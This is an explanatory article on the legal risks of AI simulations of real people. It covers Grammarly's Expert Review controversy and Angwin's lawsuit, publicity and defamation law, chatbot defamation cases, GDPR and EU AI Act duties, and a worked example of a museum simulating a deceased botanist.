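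Superhuman defended the feature by saying that the experts appeared because their published works were publicly available and widely cited, and that it did not claim their endorsement or participation, according to eWEEK's *Grammarly’s AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent* (2026). A disclaimer denied any affiliation or endorsement, but Newton found it a few hundred words down a support page. In a later interview, quoted in The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*, chief executive Shishir Mehrotra defended the use of names as attribution: "If your work is used, should you be attributed? Yes, I think you should."

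There is good reason to credit Carreyrou for a technique in one of his books, but that doesn't justify putting his name on a new recommendation about an article he has never read. According to eWEEK, some of the links meant to let users check the connection to his work led to archived, spammy or mismatched pages.

Superhuman first offered to remove experts who emailed to opt out. On 11 March 2026 the company disabled the feature, and Mehrotra acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt the feature had misrepresented their voices, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026).

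Angwin sued the same day in federal court in New York. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without consent, which she believes is at least hundreds of people. Her complaint alleges violations of California's common-law right of publicity, section 3344 of California's Civil Code, and sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, with unjust enrichment as an alternative claim. It doesn't allege defamation or false endorsement. Mehrotra called the claims "without merit" in a statement quoted by Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a page that tracks the case, listed no ruling as of June 2026.

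### Commercial use of a name

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Under California's common-law test, as set out in Angwin's complaint, the defendant must have used the plaintiff's identity without consent, gained an advantage from the name or likeness, and caused an injury. Section 3344 of the state's Civil Code covers anyone who knowingly uses a name on products or to advertise them. New York requires written consent to use a living person's name for advertising or trade.

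None of these tests depends on whether the advice was accurate or whether users thought Angwin had written it. Better retrieval wouldn't defeat the claim, and a clear label might not either. The fact that her articles are publicly available also doesn't mean she consented to the sale of a product with her name on it.

Free speech is a more promising defence for a builder. Journalists, biographers and novelists can usually write about real people without permission. When free speech conflicts with the right of publicity, California courts ask whether a work adds enough creative expression to transform the person's likeness, or mainly imitates it. The test could favour a satirical simulation over a faithful one, because a faithful one is meant to imitate. It is unclear how courts will apply the test to generated text.

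### False endorsement

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits uses of a name that are likely to confuse people about whether someone is affiliated with a product or approves of it. Courts look at evidence such as how well known the person is, how the seller presents the name, and whether customers were actually confused.

A disclaimer matters much more in a false-endorsement claim under the Lanham Act than in a publicity claim. In its disclaimer, Grammarly denied the kind of connection the Act covers, but a customer could use the product without opening the support page where the disclaimer appeared. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that a scholar's appearance in the tool "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to". If Grammarly had put its denial beside each comment, a false-endorsement claim would be much harder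 to win, but Angwin could still have brought the claims she did.

### When an altered quotation is false

In the United States, a plaintiff suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact to someone else, that the statement was damaging to the plaintiff's reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. An invented quotation that makes someone look wise is therefore rarely defamatory. To establish fault, a private person usually has to prove negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, as Nolo's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel* explains.

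The main American authority on altered quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. The journalist Janet Malcolm had quoted the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson as saying that senior colleagues regarded him as "an intellectual gigolo". The tapes of their interviews contained a milder remark, that they felt he was a private asset but a public liability. The Court held that deliberately altering someone's words doesn't count as a knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. It ruled that a jury could find such a change in the "gigolo" quotation, but not in Masson's explanation of why he had changed his middle name. Malcolm quoted him as saying the new name "sounded better", while on tape he said he just liked it. A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

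Suppose Clara Venn, the imaginary botanist, is alive and once told an interviewer, "I was sometimes slow to check my dates." If a simulation of her answers "I didn't always check my dates promptly", the quotation is invented but the meaning is the same, so Venn would have no case. If it answers "I made up some of my dates", the meaning has changed materially and the quotation could ruin her reputation. A builder who applied only the legal test would leave the first answer in quotation marks, although Venn never said it.

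The Court also recognised that a false quotation can do harm in two ways. It may assert something untrue about the speaker, such as a criminal conviction, or it may suggest an unpleasant attitude that the speaker doesn't hold, whether or not the facts in the quotation are right. A first-person simulation can easily cause the second kind of harm, for example by having Venn mock a student's illness.

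The Court also noted that readers may not take quotation marks literally when a work describes itself as a docudrama or historical fiction. Labelling a simulation therefore gives its builder some protection, but less if the builder also advertises it as true to the record.

### What a disclaimer did for OpenAI

The first major American ruling on a chatbot's false statements came in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost. According to the law firm Benesch, the court held that the output had no defamatory meaning because OpenAI explicitly warned users about inaccuracies, and that OpenAI lacked the required state of mind.

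The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that only one person received the statement. The recipient knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings during his research, and concluded that the statement was false before acting on it. Walters also couldn't show any recoverable damages. The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to settle much, though he notes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit has no future.

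In later cases, readers did not have those doubts, or may not have had them. In *LTL LED v. Google*, a company alleges that a Google AI tool invented a statement about it that the cited sources did not support, and that customers then cancelled contracts. If the allegation is right, the citations made the invented statement more convincing. The company is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

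In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware Superior Court over output from its chatbot Bard, which allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault (Claims Journal, 2026). Google argued that the chatbot had not legally published the statements and that no identifiable audience had relied on them, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams applied ordinary defamation precedents and refused to dismiss the case. Courts assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck. But she did not treat chatbot output as exempt from defamation law, so companies can't count on getting such cases dismissed early.

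The Walters ruling therefore helps a builder most when users have read the warning and have reason to doubt the answer. It helps less when the simulation is designed to be convincing, or when someone forwards an answer to a reader who never saw the warning.

### Data protection

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable living person even if it is false, so it covers opinions and memories that a simulation invents for that person. The builder needs a lawful basis for using this information and must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. The person can ask for it to be corrected or deleted, and in many cases can object to its use.

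Information about a person's political opinions, religion or health has extra legal protection. An exception covers information the person has manifestly made public, but it fits recorded statements much better than statements a simulation projects. It may apply to a politician's published view on taxes, but it is hard to see how it could cover a guess about the politician's religion. National exemptions for journalism, scholarship and art may help some builders.

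A general warning may not satisfy the accuracy rule. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Noyb argued that a disclaimer doesn't make false personal data lawful.

The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, although EU member states may make their own rules. American and English law don't allow defamation claims over statements made about someone after their death. Some US states give more protection to dead people's names.

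### Digital replica laws and EU transparency duties

Legislators wrote most digital replica laws with copied faces and voices in mind. Text simulations often fall outside these new laws but are still covered by older rules on names.

| Rule | Does it cover text alone? | Does it cover the dead? | Is it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344 | Yes, if the name is on a product or in advertising | No | Yes |
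| California, section 3344.1 | Yes for commercial use of a name; no for the replica rule, which covers voice and likeness | Yes, for 70 years, if the identity had commercial value | Yes |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Yes, for use of a name in advertising or trade | No | Yes |
| New York, section 50-f | Yes for commercial use of a name; no for the replica rule | Yes, for 40 years, if the person was domiciled in New York at death | Yes |
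| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Yes, for commercial use of a name | Yes, for at least 10 years | Yes, since July 2024 |
| Federal NO FAKES bill | No, only voice and visual likeness | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, notice that a user is dealing with AI | Yes | Yes, whoever the system imitates | Yes, since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, label on deepfakes | No, only image, audio and video | Unclear, because the definition refers to "existing persons" | Yes, since August 2026 |
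| EU AI Act, label on text about matters of public interest | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |

Angwin has written that at least 25 American states have publicity statutes similar to New York's, so the table is only a sample. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with intimate images, so it doesn't affect a text simulation. The NO FAKES Act was still a bill in March 2026, when the Authors Guild asked Congress to add express protection for authors' names. Without that addition, it would not have helped Angwin, because Grammarly didn't copy her face or voice.

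Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the European duties. A company that provides a chatbot must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. An organisation that publishes generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A museum could use this exemption for a fixed set of checked answers, but not for open conversation.

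Article 50 also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply, so a builder using an older model should check which deadline applies. A reader can't tell from such a mark which statements about Venn came from her letters.

### Developers' own rules

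A builder also has to follow the model supplier's terms of use. Breaking them can lead to loss of access to the model, but the simulated person may still have a legal claim even if the builder follows them.

Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 forbids deceptive impersonation of an individual, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids using output to convince people that they are communicating with a human, and requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. None of these clauses rules out an openly labelled simulation. Only Google's mentions the dead, so it is the most relevant to a museum.

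Rules on invented quotations are narrower. In the system prompts it published for its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". These prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so developers who build on the model directly have to include any such rule in their own system prompts. Even in the apps, neither rule covers people who are not public figures, such as an obscure botanist. The rule on quotes is also limited to persuasive content, so it doesn't cover an anecdote about moss.

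The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. A simulation that followed this ranking would not answer a question about Venn's first schoolteacher. But the ranking concerns answers to factual questions, and an instruction to stay in character works against it. OpenAI has since revised the document, and all these companies change their rules often, so the builder should save a copy of the versions that apply on the day of release.

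### Releasing a simulated Clara Venn

Suppose Venn lived in Britain until her death in 1999, and a museum in New York wants to offer a text simulation of her in a gallery and on its website. Nobody can sue for defaming Venn, and New York's law on the dead doesn't apply because she was not domiciled there, but the museum still has several decisions to make.

The museum needs permission to use the letters, even if it owns the physical copies. Copyright in unpublished letters normally belongs to the writer's heirs, and in the United States it lasts for 70 years after the writer's death. The museum should ask the heirs to approve the simulation in the same agreement, although the law may not require it. California can refuse to enforce a performer's contract that permits a digital replica without a reasonably specific description of its uses, and that standard is sensible here too. The agreement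 could allow a gallery screen and a website for three years, exclude advertising and merchandise, and name a relative who can end the project. Kaag gave specific permission for his own chatbot. He recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, which has a contract for the material and uses it verbatim with attribution.

The living people in Venn's letters are a bigger legal risk than Venn herself. If the simulation generates a false claim that a living colleague stole a specimen, the colleague can sue. Data protection law may also apply if the colleague or the website's visitors are in Europe. The museum can remove private details about living people from the corpus and hold back any answer that names a living person until an editor has checked it.

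The label has to make clear to visitors who wrote the words. "AI can make mistakes" is a warning about errors, but visitors could still think Venn said the sentence. "Inspired by Clara Venn" repeats Grammarly's ambiguity. A better label is "A computer program wrote this answer using Clara Venn's letters. These are not her words." The museum should show a notice before the first question and put this label directly above every answer, in the same size type as the answer. If an answer quotes a letter, the quotation needs to be marked and dated separately, because "These are not her words" would be false for that part.

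Visitors will copy answers without the label. Software can add the label when someone uses a copy button, but a visitor can also retype a sentence or crop a screenshot. A third-person answer such as "Venn would probably have distrusted identification apps" is the surest protection, because its wording marks it as a guess about Venn. To test whether answers could be mistaken for Venn's own words, staff can paste a few dozen into an email before release and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the exhibit what Venn said.

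Each factual claim should also link to the page of the letter that supports it, and the museum should check those links by hand.

Relatives, colleagues and historians need a way to report mistakes. Grammarly's opt-out depended on people discovering that the tool was using their names, and Newton couldn't get his own simulated advice because customers had no way to choose a particular expert. The museum can put a contact address beside the label and let anyone named in the corpus ask what the simulation has produced about them. When a complaint arrives, staff should block the disputed answer before investigating. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may consider whether a company recklessly failed to correct a false statement after notice. A public list of corrections would help visitors who left believing an error. If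 the family withdraws permission, the museum can switch off the simulation and delete its files, but it can't recall copies that other people hold.

All of this depends on the museum keeping logs. For every answer, it should record the question, the exact output, the time, the model version, the instructions and the passages supplied. Visitors may type private things about themselves, so the museum should avoid storing their names and set a date for deleting their questions. The outputs are worth keeping longer. If a newspaper attributes a sentence to Venn five years later, an archivist can search the letters and then the log, and tell the editor whether the museum's simulation wrote it.
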